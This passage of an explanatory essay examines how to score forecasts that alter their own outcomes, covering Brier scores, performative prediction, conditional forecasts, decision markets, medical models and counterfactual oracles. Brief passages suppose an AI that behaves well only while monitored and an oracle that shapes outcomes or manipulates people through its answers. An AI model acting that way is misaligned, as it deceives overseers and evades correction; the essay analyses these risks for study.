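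Tetlock and Mellers propose that analysts give numerical probabilities for clearly defined events and that agencies score them over many forecasts. Readers can take "might" to mean 20% or 80%, so a forecast that uses the word is hard to fault or learn from. With numbers, an agency can check whether events it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and whether it gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The basic score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so exaggerating a threat to get attention worsens an analyst's score. Elected leaders can decide separately how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

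Intelligence officials object that probabilities are inappropriate for the unique events they deal with. Tetlock and Mellers concede that one outcome can't refute a forecast of 90%, but a long series of such forecasts can still show overconfidence. They also recognize that vagueness protects analysts from blame, and that few politicians want to say publicly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one attack on an American city. Friedman noted in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2014) that American agencies complained of getting too little credit but had never systematically measured how accurate their estimates were.

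Better records would show a great deal about forecasts that nobody acts on, but scoring still couldn't distinguish an attack that was deterred from one that was never planned. If an analyst gives an attack a 90% chance and the government then deters it, the analyst gets the same bad score as someone who gave a 90% chance to an imaginary threat. The analyst could instead forecast what would happen if the government did nothing. IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, later funded a program on counterfactual forecasting.

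### AI misuse and AI accidents

People who plan to misuse AI can react to a warning much as an army can. If a developer adds safeguards after a warning about cyberattacks, a criminal may give up, wait, switch to another model or pose as a security researcher. A quiet year may therefore hide plans that people abandoned or postponed. Police sometimes learn of these plans later, from a seized computer or a defendant's account of what went wrong. But they can be harder to detect than military plans, because satellites can photograph a tank division, while one person who loses interest in a crime may leave no trace. Because there are many potential criminals, however, researchers can study how often attempts occur instead of arguing about one president's decision.

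Unlike an adversary, a software fault in a hospital's AI system doesn't change its behavior because engineers are looking for it. If the system gives a dangerous answer in 10 of 1,000 test cases, engineers can repair it, run the same cases again and compare the counts. A warning about accidents can still be self-defeating, as some Y2K warnings probably were, but only because people repaired or avoided the hazard. Anyone who claims that a warning prevented an accident should therefore be able to point to the repair or the precaution.

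The distinction would not hold for an AI system that pursued goals of its own and could tell when its developers were watching. Such a system might behave well under close monitoring and cause harm when the monitoring weakened. Its developers would then have the same problem as Israel's analysts in 1973, because good behavior after an alert could mean either that the threat was never real or that the system was waiting for weaker monitoring.

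## Can a forecast that changes its own outcome be scored fairly?

An analyst whose warning deters an attack gets a bad score because scoring compares the forecast with what happened. The most common method, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then:

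penalty = (o − p)²

The Brier score is the average penalty over many questions, so lower is better. Someone who gives an outbreak a 70% chance gets a penalty of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.25. In general, if the true probability is q:

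expected penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero if the forecaster knows q and reports it honestly. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when q is 50%, and forecasters normally can't change it.

That last point is an assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring openly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. If a forecast prompts a response, changing p also changes q, and the proof that honesty gives the best score no longer works. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts "performative". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, gives as examples stock-price predictions that affect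 trading and climate forecasts that affect policy.

### An outbreak that nobody can forecast correctly

Boeken and colleagues describe an extreme case. Officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 1/2. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. The forecaster must publish a single number.

| Forecast | Do officials act? | Outbreak? | Penalty |
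|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | Yes | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | No | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | Yes | No | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | Yes | No | 0.81 |

No forecast can be correct here, because any number above 1/2 makes the true probability of an outbreak 0, and any other number makes it 1. Even a forecaster who understands the situation perfectly must give a wrong number, and the Brier score favors the more harmful one. Someone who says 0.9 prevents the outbreak and gets a penalty of 0.81. Someone who says 0.5 triggers no action, lets the outbreak happen and gets a penalty of 0.25, the lowest available.

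In this case the forecaster could say 0.51 and prevent the outbreak for an extra penalty of only 0.01. But if officials acted only on forecasts above 0.9, a forecast of exactly 0.9 would let the outbreak happen and receive a penalty of 0.01, while any forecast high enough to prevent it would receive a penalty above 0.81. A forecaster who prevents an outbreak therefore scores worse when officials need a higher forecast to act.

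### Honest forecasts when the response is gradual

At least one correct forecast always exists if the true probability changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 30% when the forecast is 0, and falls by half a percentage point for every point in the forecast, so that a forecast of p makes the true chance q = 0.3 − 0.5p. A published forecast of 20% then makes the true chance 20%. This is a fixed point, a forecast that the forecaster still believes after publishing it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty.

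The honest forecast usually doesn't get the best score. A forecaster who says 20% in this example expects a penalty of 0.16. One who says 27.5% frightens people a little more, which lowers the true chance to about 16% and the expected penalty to 0.149. The second forecast is less accurate, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which reduces the expected penalty by more than the inaccuracy adds.

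When the risk is above 50%, the incentive reverses, because a stronger response would bring the chance closer to 50% and make the outcome harder to predict. If q = 0.9 − 0.5p, the honest forecast is 60%, but the best-scoring one is 57.5%. With the Brier score and a gradual response like these, some calculus gives the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability:

p − q = s × (p − 0.5)

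Here s is the change in q for each unit of change in p, which is −0.5 in both examples. For self-defeating warnings s is negative, so the best-scoring forecast is closer to 50% than the true probability is. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore exaggerate small risks and play down large ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that matches the probabilities that result from making it), whichever proper scoring rule is used. In their simulations, which had five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects of the forecast on the world, errors of more than 5–10% were common. These were toy models, so they don't show how large real forecasters' errors would be.

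For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as anyone likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But these rules reward accuracy very unevenly. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 2/3 and a few cents when it is near 1/2. They proved that every such rule has this defect, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

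Not rewarding forecasters for their influence can work better. In a series of events, the forecaster could set each new forecast to the probability that the previous one produced. In the first gradual example, a forecaster who starts at 0 would next say 30%, then 15%, then 22.5%, and would settle at the honest 20%. In the case with the threshold at 1/2, the same method would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, end up close to fixed points if each trader has little effect on the price.

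Even an honest forecast can do harm. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected penalty, 0.09, although the bank is much more likely to survive if the newspaper publishes 10%.

### Separate forecasts for action and no action

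In the example of the outbreak with a threshold, the forecaster can answer correctly by giving two probabilities instead of one: 1 if officials do nothing and 0 if they order distancing. Both remain correct whatever officials decide after reading them. The first is a no-action projection expressed as a probability.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on. In symbols:

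P(outbreak | action, forecast) = P(outbreak | action)

Boeken and colleagues call this "forecast-invariance". It fails if a frightening forecast leads people to stay at home without an order, as many did in 2020, because then the outbreak may not happen even if officials do nothing. The forecaster can sometimes fix this by including people's own behavior in the condition, for example by making a separate forecast for each level of social contact. Forecast-invariance can also fail if a third factor influences both the officials and the outbreak. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only what can influence what, only forecast-invariance guarantees that a correct forecast exists. They acknowledge that it may be hard to justify in practice.

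A simpler way to make the scores fairer is to forecast only a short time ahead. Researchers did this for COVID-19 in Germany and Poland, so that new public health measures had little chance to affect the numbers. But a warning that arrives too late for anyone to respond isn't very useful.

### Why conditional forecasts can reward lies

Officials either act or don't, so one of the two forecasts never gets a score. This gives the forecaster a reason to lie. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm that also works for an outbreak. Suppose closing schools has a 50% chance of containing the disease and a travel ban has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads officials to close the schools and expects a penalty of 0.25, because a 50% event is the hardest to predict. But if the forecaster says that closing schools has only a 20% chance, officials ban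 travel instead, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Officials have then chosen the worse policy, and the forecaster's record shows only accurate forecasts because nobody ever tests the lie.

Scoring only the forecast for the action officials take can also reward alarmism. Suppose an outbreak has a 40% chance if officials do nothing and a 2% chance if they act, but acting is expensive, so they act only if they think the no-action risk is above 50%. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24. A forecaster who exaggerates the no-action risk to 90% gets officials to act and expects a penalty of about 0.02. If instead the outbreak is nearly certain without action and the effect of acting is hard to predict, the forecaster can expect a lower penalty by telling officials that acting is useless.

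Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this in general. Let S(F, P) be the expected score of forecast F when the true probability is P, with higher scores better. Let P₀ be the true probability under an option whose result is hard to predict, P₁ the true probability under an easier one, and F a wrong forecast for the easier one, such that:

S(P₀, P₀) < S(F, P₁) < S(P₁, P₁)

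This means a wrong forecast for the easy option scores better than a perfect forecast for the hard one. If officials choose the easy option only when they receive the wrong forecast, the forecaster gets a better score by giving it.

In their numerical example, the event has a 50% chance under the first option and a 25% chance under the second. Officials choose the second only if the forecaster gives it at least 40% and gives the first at most 40%. A forecaster who says 40% for both gets the second option chosen, so this time even the scored forecast is wrong. That forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an honest one. Even if officials choose at random a third of the time, lying still has the lower expected penalty, at 0.22 compared with 0.24.

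The proof allows officials to respond to forecasts in any way, however strange. It does not rule out fixes that restrict how officials choose, or that use more information than one forecast and one outcome.

### Four repairs and their costs

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues have officials choose their action at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose officials act with probability 95% and do nothing with probability 5%. The scorer multiplies the penalty by about 1.05 if they act and by 20 if they do nothing. The expected penalty is then the sum of the penalties for both forecasts, one for each action, however likely each action was. In the alarmism example, this total is 0.26 for the honest forecaster and 0.51 for one who claims 90%, so exaggeration no longer lowers the penalty.

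If officials choose their response partly at random so that forecasts can be scored fairly, they must sometimes do nothing about a real threat. Making this rarer makes the scores more extreme. If they do nothing once in 1,000 times, they have to multiply the forecaster's penalty in that case by 1,000, and the forecaster's record will depend largely on whether the rare case has come up. But Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being chosen. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often can't commit themselves to taking a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Random choice is therefore best for low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as which towns get a flu leaflet first. In those cases it also provides a comparison group for estimating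 how much harm the response prevented.

In later work, Chen, Kash and Ruberry considered asking a single expert to recommend an action instead. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to pay for such advice with a share in the decision-maker's results, as a company might pay a consultant in stock. Suppose an outbreak costs society 100 and distancing costs 10. An expert who bears a small share of these costs wants officials to act when the threat is serious, and loses by causing needless distancing.

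This method requires someone to put deaths and lost schooling on a single scale. It also reveals less than a probability forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the method can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and how good its result will be on average. If the payment also depended on accuracy about other details, the expert would be tempted to recommend whichever action had the most predictable result. Boeken and colleagues show that officials can safely add a bonus for accuracy if it is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. But officials have to know that difference, and the bonus doesn't test the forecast for an action they didn't take. The payment gives the expert a good reason to be honest but, like an intelligence analyst's score, it doesn't show whether officials averted a real threat or the threat was imaginary.

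Boeken and colleagues propose a different fix, which scores only the forecaster's error, (p − q)², the squared gap between the forecast and the event's actual probability. A perfect forecast then gets a penalty of zero however unpredictable the event is, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering officials towards predictable options. The scorer has to estimate q from repeated cases. If the forecast was 30% and the event happened in 40 of 100 cases, the squared gap is 0.01. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 99 to correct for chance leaves about 0.0076.

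This estimate is right on average but unreliable in small samples. With 4 events in 10 cases, the same calculation gives −0.017, even though a squared error can't be negative. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each action, and in practice many more, so it suits yearly flu warnings in many districts but not a single pandemic. It also does not test forecasts for actions that nobody took.

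Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is their accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so one who steers officials towards an easy question helps the rivals just as much. Hudson proves that officials can then identify and choose the best action without randomizing. However, the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and real experts disagree about them.

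### Medical models that seem to fail because they work

Hospitals use statistical models to predict which patients will have a heart attack or survive an illness, and doctors who act on a prediction can make it wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly estimates a 40% risk of a heart attack for 100 patients and a 10% risk for another 100. Doctors treat the high-risk group and cut its risk to 10%, which prevents 30 heart attacks. The model now looks useless, because the patients it rated high-risk have no more heart attacks than the rest.

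A common measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random one who didn't, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. If the hospital retrained the model on the new data, the model would rate the first group as low risk. Doctors might then stop treating those patients, and the heart attacks would return.

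van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the opposite can also happen. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects, and keeps it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die even sooner, and the model appears to predict survival at least as well as before.

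Suppose 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 50 of 100 with fast-growing tumors survive for six months when everyone gets radiotherapy. If withholding radiotherapy from the fast-growing group cuts its survivors to 30, the model's AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65, and 20 more people die within six months. A hospital that judged its models by their accuracy after deployment would keep this model and discard the one that prevented heart attacks.

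A change in accuracy can still be informative if we know what doctors did before they had the model. In the simple two-group case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze, suppose doctors use a model to treat only high-risk patients. A fall in the AUC then means the model helped if doctors previously treated nobody, but did harm if they previously treated everyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it changed nothing. To find out whether a model helps patients, a hospital needs to compare their health with and without it, preferably in a randomized trial.

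### The counterfactual oracle

Researchers now train AI forecasters with proper scoring rules as the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of these rules on questions about news events that had already happened. The models couldn't change those events, so the assumption that forecasts don't influence outcomes held during training. It may not hold when people act on the models' forecasts. Hudson warns that a model trained only on past events might choose forecasts partly for their effects when it knows it can influence the outcome.

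Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. Their worry was that a very capable one might use its answers to manipulate people. In their design, the "counterfactual oracle", a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the AI gets no reward for it:

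reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

Here, I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and S is a proper scoring rule. Since only hidden answers count, the AI does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

In the outbreak example with a threshold, the oracle's best answer is that the probability of an outbreak is 1. Officials who read this will order distancing and prevent the outbreak, but the oracle gets no penalty for the missed forecast. If the answer stays hidden and nobody else warns the officials, the outbreak happens and the forecast is correct.

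Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions kept hidden but not for published ones. An investor would have preferred a published forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, because the company would then have earned 10.5. For a warning, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is usually more useful, because officials want to know what they are trying to prevent.

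The main drawback is that some real warnings go unread. The AI also learns only from the hidden answers, so if the design hides one answer in 100, the AI needs about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 outcomes. It therefore can't learn about rare catastrophes from experience, and hiding a warning of one could be disastrous.

Officials must also avoid asking a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its forecast will describe a world in which they read the second warning and act on it. Human experts create the same problem. If epidemiologists would raise the alarm anyway, the oracle's correct answer may be that no outbreak is coming, even though the danger is real.

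In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) designs a counterfactual oracle that chooses its answers by planning in a model of an imaginary world and gives those answers in the real one. Such a system could answer as if nobody would read its answers, without anyone having to discard real warnings. But the answers would be only as good as its model of a world where nobody reads them, and if people always read them, nobody could check that model directly.

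## How should conditional and counterfactual questions be written and resolved?

Forecasting platforms often write a separate question for each possible response, because they can't randomize which laws pass or hide their forecasts from everyone. One question might be "If Congress passes an AI testing law by 30 June, will there be a serious AI incident in the following year?" The other would be the same except that Congress doesn't pass a law by then. Each question has a condition, a deadline for the condition, and an outcome. On 1 July the platform voids the question whose condition wasn't met, and later scores only the other one.

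Prediction markets handle conditional questions by refunding trades if the condition isn't met. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, on condition that Dynomight gives up the pseudonym. A trader buys the contract for 12 cents. If Dynomight is still pseudonymous at the end of 2027, the trader gets the 12 cents back. Otherwise, the contract pays $1 if Dynomight has come out against aspartame and nothing if not. The trader therefore only needs to think about worlds in which the condition holds.

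### A law that halves the risk and looks useless

Subtracting one forecast in a pair from the other can misstate the law's effect, because Congress may be more likely to pass the law when AI is dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely worlds, and AI is dangerous in half of them and fairly calm in the rest. Congress passes the testing law in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the calm ones, and the law halves the risk of an incident in both.

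| | Law passes | Law doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous worlds | 80 incidents in 400 worlds (20%) | 40 in 100 (40%) |
| Calm worlds | 5 in 100 (5%) | 40 in 400 (10%) |
| All worlds | 85 in 500 (17%) | 80 in 500 (16%) |

The law would halve the share of worlds that have an incident, from 25% if Congress never passed it to 12.5% if Congress always did. A perfect forecaster would nevertheless answer 17% if the law passes and 16% if it doesn't, which makes the law look useless. Both forecasts are correct conditional probabilities, but they don't measure the law's effect, because Congress mostly passes it in worlds where the danger is greater (confounding).

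The problem gets worse as legislators get better at recognizing danger. If Congress passed the law in 95% of dangerous worlds and only 5% of calm ones, incidents would be about 19% likely with the law and 11.5% likely without it. A law that halves the risk would then seem to increase it by two-thirds.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example about masks. A forecaster may be sure that a mask mandate saves lives and still predict more COVID-19 deaths if the government imposes one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

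### How to get closer to the effect

One remedy is to ask about each level of danger separately. Forecasters would then give 20% with the law and 40% without it for the dangerous worlds, and 5% and 10% for the calm ones, which shows that the law halves the risk. But someone has to measure the danger before the vote, and a rough measure removes only part of the confounding. If the measure classifies 80% of worlds correctly, then in the worlds labelled dangerous the law seems to cut the risk from 25% to 19%, when the real cut is from 34% to 17%.

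Another approach is to fix the timing. Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that the government implements a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged in the short run. Forecasters can then ignore the politics that would lead to the policy. In the example they would answer 12.5%, the risk if the law applied in every world. That is only 4 percentage points below the unconditional forecast of 16.5%, because Congress passes the law in half of the worlds anyway. To get the full effect of 12.5 points, forecasters must also estimate the risk if Congress certainly doesn't pass the law. But nobody can resolve a question worded this way by waiting, because laws don't pass without a reason.

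A question can also use near-random variation in whether the law passes. It might count only if the law passes or fails by one or two votes, since an illness or a delayed flight could decide such a vote regardless of how dangerous the world is. But the platform would have to void most of these questions, and party leaders who can count votes may hold a vote only when they expect to win, so even close results may not be random. A lottery avoids this bias. If a regulator can test only half of the AI developers and picks them by lot, the difference between the forecasts for a developer if it is tested and if it is not is an estimate of the effect of testing.

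### Can markets choose policies?

In a decision market, the prices of conditional contracts help determine which condition occurs. A government might pass the testing law only if traders think incidents are less likely with it. The economist Robin Hanson described such markets in 1999 and later called their use in government "futarchy". Dynomight objected in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies. Others had made the point earlier, including in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which describes a hypothetical society that adopts futarchy and makes the wrong decision as a result.

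Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organizer reveals which side B lands on a day before the markets close, then flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price. Those contracts pay $1 if the coin lands heads, and traders in the other coin get their money back.

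Coin A is slightly better, but before the announcement traders sensibly bid B far above it. Someone who pays 90 cents for B gets $1 if B turns out to be the heads coin. If B is the tails coin, its price collapses, the organizer flips A instead, and the trader gets the 90 cents back. The price of B should therefore approach $1, even though its chance of heads is 59%.

The prices were right once the organizer had revealed the truth, so no bad decision followed. Dynomight then described a version in which the error can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer settles the markets and an equal chance that the organizer reveals the truth about B. Until one of these happens, B is therefore worth about 74 cents to a trader. If the markets settle before the truth is revealed, the organizer flips the worse coin.

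In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. Organizations can avoid this by letting people who have the decision-maker's information trade, and by announcing the time of the decision just before making it. They can also make some decisions at random. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

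These remedies should work for an organization that controls its own decisions, but they don't work for a website's question about whether Congress will pass a law by June. Members of Congress will learn more before they vote, some of it in secret, and they won't schedule the vote to suit traders. Dynomight is therefore right about most of the conditional questions people now use to discuss AI policy, even if Hanson is right that a careful organization could run a good decision market.

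Cryptocurrency organizations have gone furthest in trying conditional markets. Butter's *Futarchy today* (2024) describes MetaDAO's approach, which judges proposals by their expected effect on the price of the organization's token. Butter preferred markets that predict a specific measure of success, partly because token prices suffer from confounding, and listed Uniswap and Optimism as users of such markets from early 2025. According to *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a proposer can also manipulate the market by pushing up the token's price conditional on the proposal passing, without creating matching value for token holders, so human reviewers still need to screen proposals.

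### Rerunning history in a game

Paired questions have to be asked in advance. People who argue about Y2K or May 1973 want to know what would have happened under a condition that never occurred, and a platform would void that question.

In 2017 the American intelligence research agency IARPA announced FOCUS, a program to find out how well people can answer counterfactual questions. Analysts who review a failure often conclude that checking their assumptions would have avoided it, but IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) pointed out that hardly anyone had measured whether such conclusions were correct.

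The IARPA program used simulated worlds because researchers can go back to an earlier point in a game, change one thing and play on to see what would have happened. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, a psychologist who took part in the program, explained that IARPA chose the strategy game Civilization V because it is complex, partly random and sensitive to early events, like real history, but lets researchers check counterfactuals. For example, a team might have to judge whether the Incas and the Swedes would have gone to war.

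IARPA later reported that hundreds of people had made predictions in simulations and that the program had made analysts better at learning from the past, but its summary gives no figures for the improvement. Some of the published results are modest. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), teams of three had 12 hours over six days to answer 18 counterfactual questions about one of five simulations. The best method of combining answers, which included each person's earlier estimates as well as the final one, lowered the error score by only 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about what really happened in the games raised the error score by 0.0019. These differences are too small to prove much, but they give a reason to doubt that people who are good at ordinary forecasting are also good at counterfactuals.

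Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" that people who learn to reason well about a game will reason better about the real world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) now provides a little evidence on this for AI forecasters. AI models read a report on the first 60 turns of the strategy game Freeciv and forecast what would happen later. Among 30 models, those that forecast the game better also tended to forecast real events better, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would be a perfect match). But this result comes from ordinary questions rather than counterfactual ones.

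For counterfactual questions, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the game continue. Simply comparing games in which a civilization did or didn't become a republic would not isolate the effect of the change, since strong civilizations might choose republics more often. A single replay can also mislead, because a war might break out by chance. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs. Their tests were small pilots, and the computer players follow fixed rules, unlike a real government or criminal.

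### Asking other people for the answer

A panel can resolve a counterfactual question by judging what would have happened. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to rule on questions that have no other source of resolution. On a counterfactual question, the council's members could easily fall for the preparedness paradox, since they would know that nothing terrible had happened. It would help to appoint them in advance, tell them what evidence to consider besides the outcome, and let them answer with a probability instead of yes or no.

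Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which doesn't require anyone to rule on the correct answer. Organizers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If people expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that could be resolved. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group that didn't expect to be scored. The researchers then asked teams of highly accurate forecasters how 13 American government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged on a ranking of the policies, which the researchers think holds up well in hindsight.

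Karger and colleagues discuss weaknesses in the method. If everyone lazily answers "zero", everyone wins, so forecasters need to believe that at least some others are working hard. A forecaster who finds an obscure but important article might also ignore it, expecting the other team to miss it. The researchers reply that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But an opponent who finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

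Shared mistakes are a more serious problem when judging old warnings. If both teams assume that a harmless outcome means a false alarm, they will predict each other's answers accurately and score well. The first experiment can't rule this out, because it used questions whose answers researchers could check. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully about a counterfactual, but agreement between the teams doesn't show that they are right.

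*Predicting The Past* (2025) suggests a slower alternative, in which historians state what they think happened where the record has gaps, then check these claims when archives open or documents turn up. For example, a historian could assign a probability to each of the three explanations for May 1973 before more Egyptian records become public.

### Conditional trees and current AI panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, has used conditional questions to find out which events would change people's minds about AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw a simplified network of earlier events that bear on an "ultimate question", whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The study ran from 2022 to 2023 and involved 21 AI experts as well as skilled general forecasters. The forecasting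 website Metaculus now lets anyone forecast the ultimate question, the four most informative earlier events, and the ultimate question conditional on each of those events.

An event is informative if learning whether it happened would change the final forecast a lot. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10% chance. They think a warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing, and they would raise their forecast to 20% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower it to about 6% if the sign doesn't appear. A sign that would raise the forecast only to 11% would hardly be worth watching for.

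These trees are useful for learning from events, but they don't show which policies work. The passage of a testing law might be very informative and raise the forecast of catastrophe, because it would suggest that Congress had seen something alarming. The forecasts also include the response people expect. A major incident that would lead governments to impose strict controls might barely change the forecast, even though it would be very bad news without those controls.

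Other AI panels use conditional questions in similar ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts worked together to find out why they disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. According to *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, the organizers asked many questions about the same final outcome under different conditions, then compared which conditions mattered most to each participant. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, addressed policy more directly. Metaculus describes a workshop where professional forecasters and subject experts considered four possible states of the world in 2030 and began estimating which policies would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. *About FRI* also lists conditional policy forecasts among the Forecasting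 Research Institute's current work.

Most of the important forecasts from these panels will not get a useful score. The platform will void some of them, and others have deadlines decades away. A question about whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people is unlikely to be resolved on Metaculus if that happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose asking forecasters to also predict another team's answer to each long-range question, which gives them feedback within days. They also propose questions about early warning signs that resolve in a few years. These scores would show who understands the other experts and the near future, but they would be only indirect evidence about the catastrophe itself.

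### Drafting an AI question

The conditional question "If the US regulates AI, will a catastrophe be avoided?" is badly written. It has no deadline, and a weak reporting rule might count as regulation. "Avoided" also implies that a catastrophe was coming, so a skeptic who expects a quiet decade can't tell whether to answer 0% or 100%.

A better version asks for two probabilities of the same outcome, one if the response happens and one if it doesn't.

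| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Response | A federal law requires independent testers to check how well each new AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations can carry out cyberattacks, before its public release |
| Minimum strength | The law is in force, and an agency has the power to block the release of a model that fails |
| Deadline for the response | 30 June 2027 |
| Outcome | From 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028, at least one cyberattack cuts off electricity to 50,000 or more US customers for at least an hour |
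| Source | The US Energy Department's published records of electricity disturbances, as they stand on 31 December 2028; if it stops publishing them, a majority of three judges named when the question opens |
| Voiding | On 1 July 2027, void the "if not" question if the law meets both requirements, and the "if so" question otherwise; nothing later voids either one |

The outcome period starts after the deadline so that the outcome can't affect whether the law passes. If the two overlapped, a blackout in May could lead Congress to pass the law in June, and the law would look dangerous because of an attack that came before it. The voiding rule ignores later events because they could also bias the comparison. If Congress suspended the law in 2028 because the danger had faded, voiding the question would remove mostly calm scenarios from the side where the law passed.

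The question also covers all cyberattacks, whether or not the attackers used AI. A testing law might lead officials to look harder for AI's role in attacks, which would raise the recorded number of AI attacks even if the true number fell. Counting all attacks avoids this bias, but including ordinary attacks makes the law's effect harder to see.

Even this version doesn't give a no-action projection, because developers might test their models voluntarily without a law. Someone who wants to know the risk without any testing has to add "no testing" to the condition, and the platform will then almost certainly void the question.

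It also doesn't measure the effect of the law. To get closer to measuring that, the platform could ask for separate forecasts depending on whether the Energy Department recorded a similar attack in the year before the deadline, as a rough measure of danger. It could also ask two teams of forecasters to suppose that the law took effect tomorrow, with everything else unchanged, and then to suppose that no such law existed until July 2028. Nobody could resolve these two hypothetical questions by observation, so the platform would have to score each team on how well it predicted the other's answers.

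## Did withholding AI models called dangerous prevent harm?

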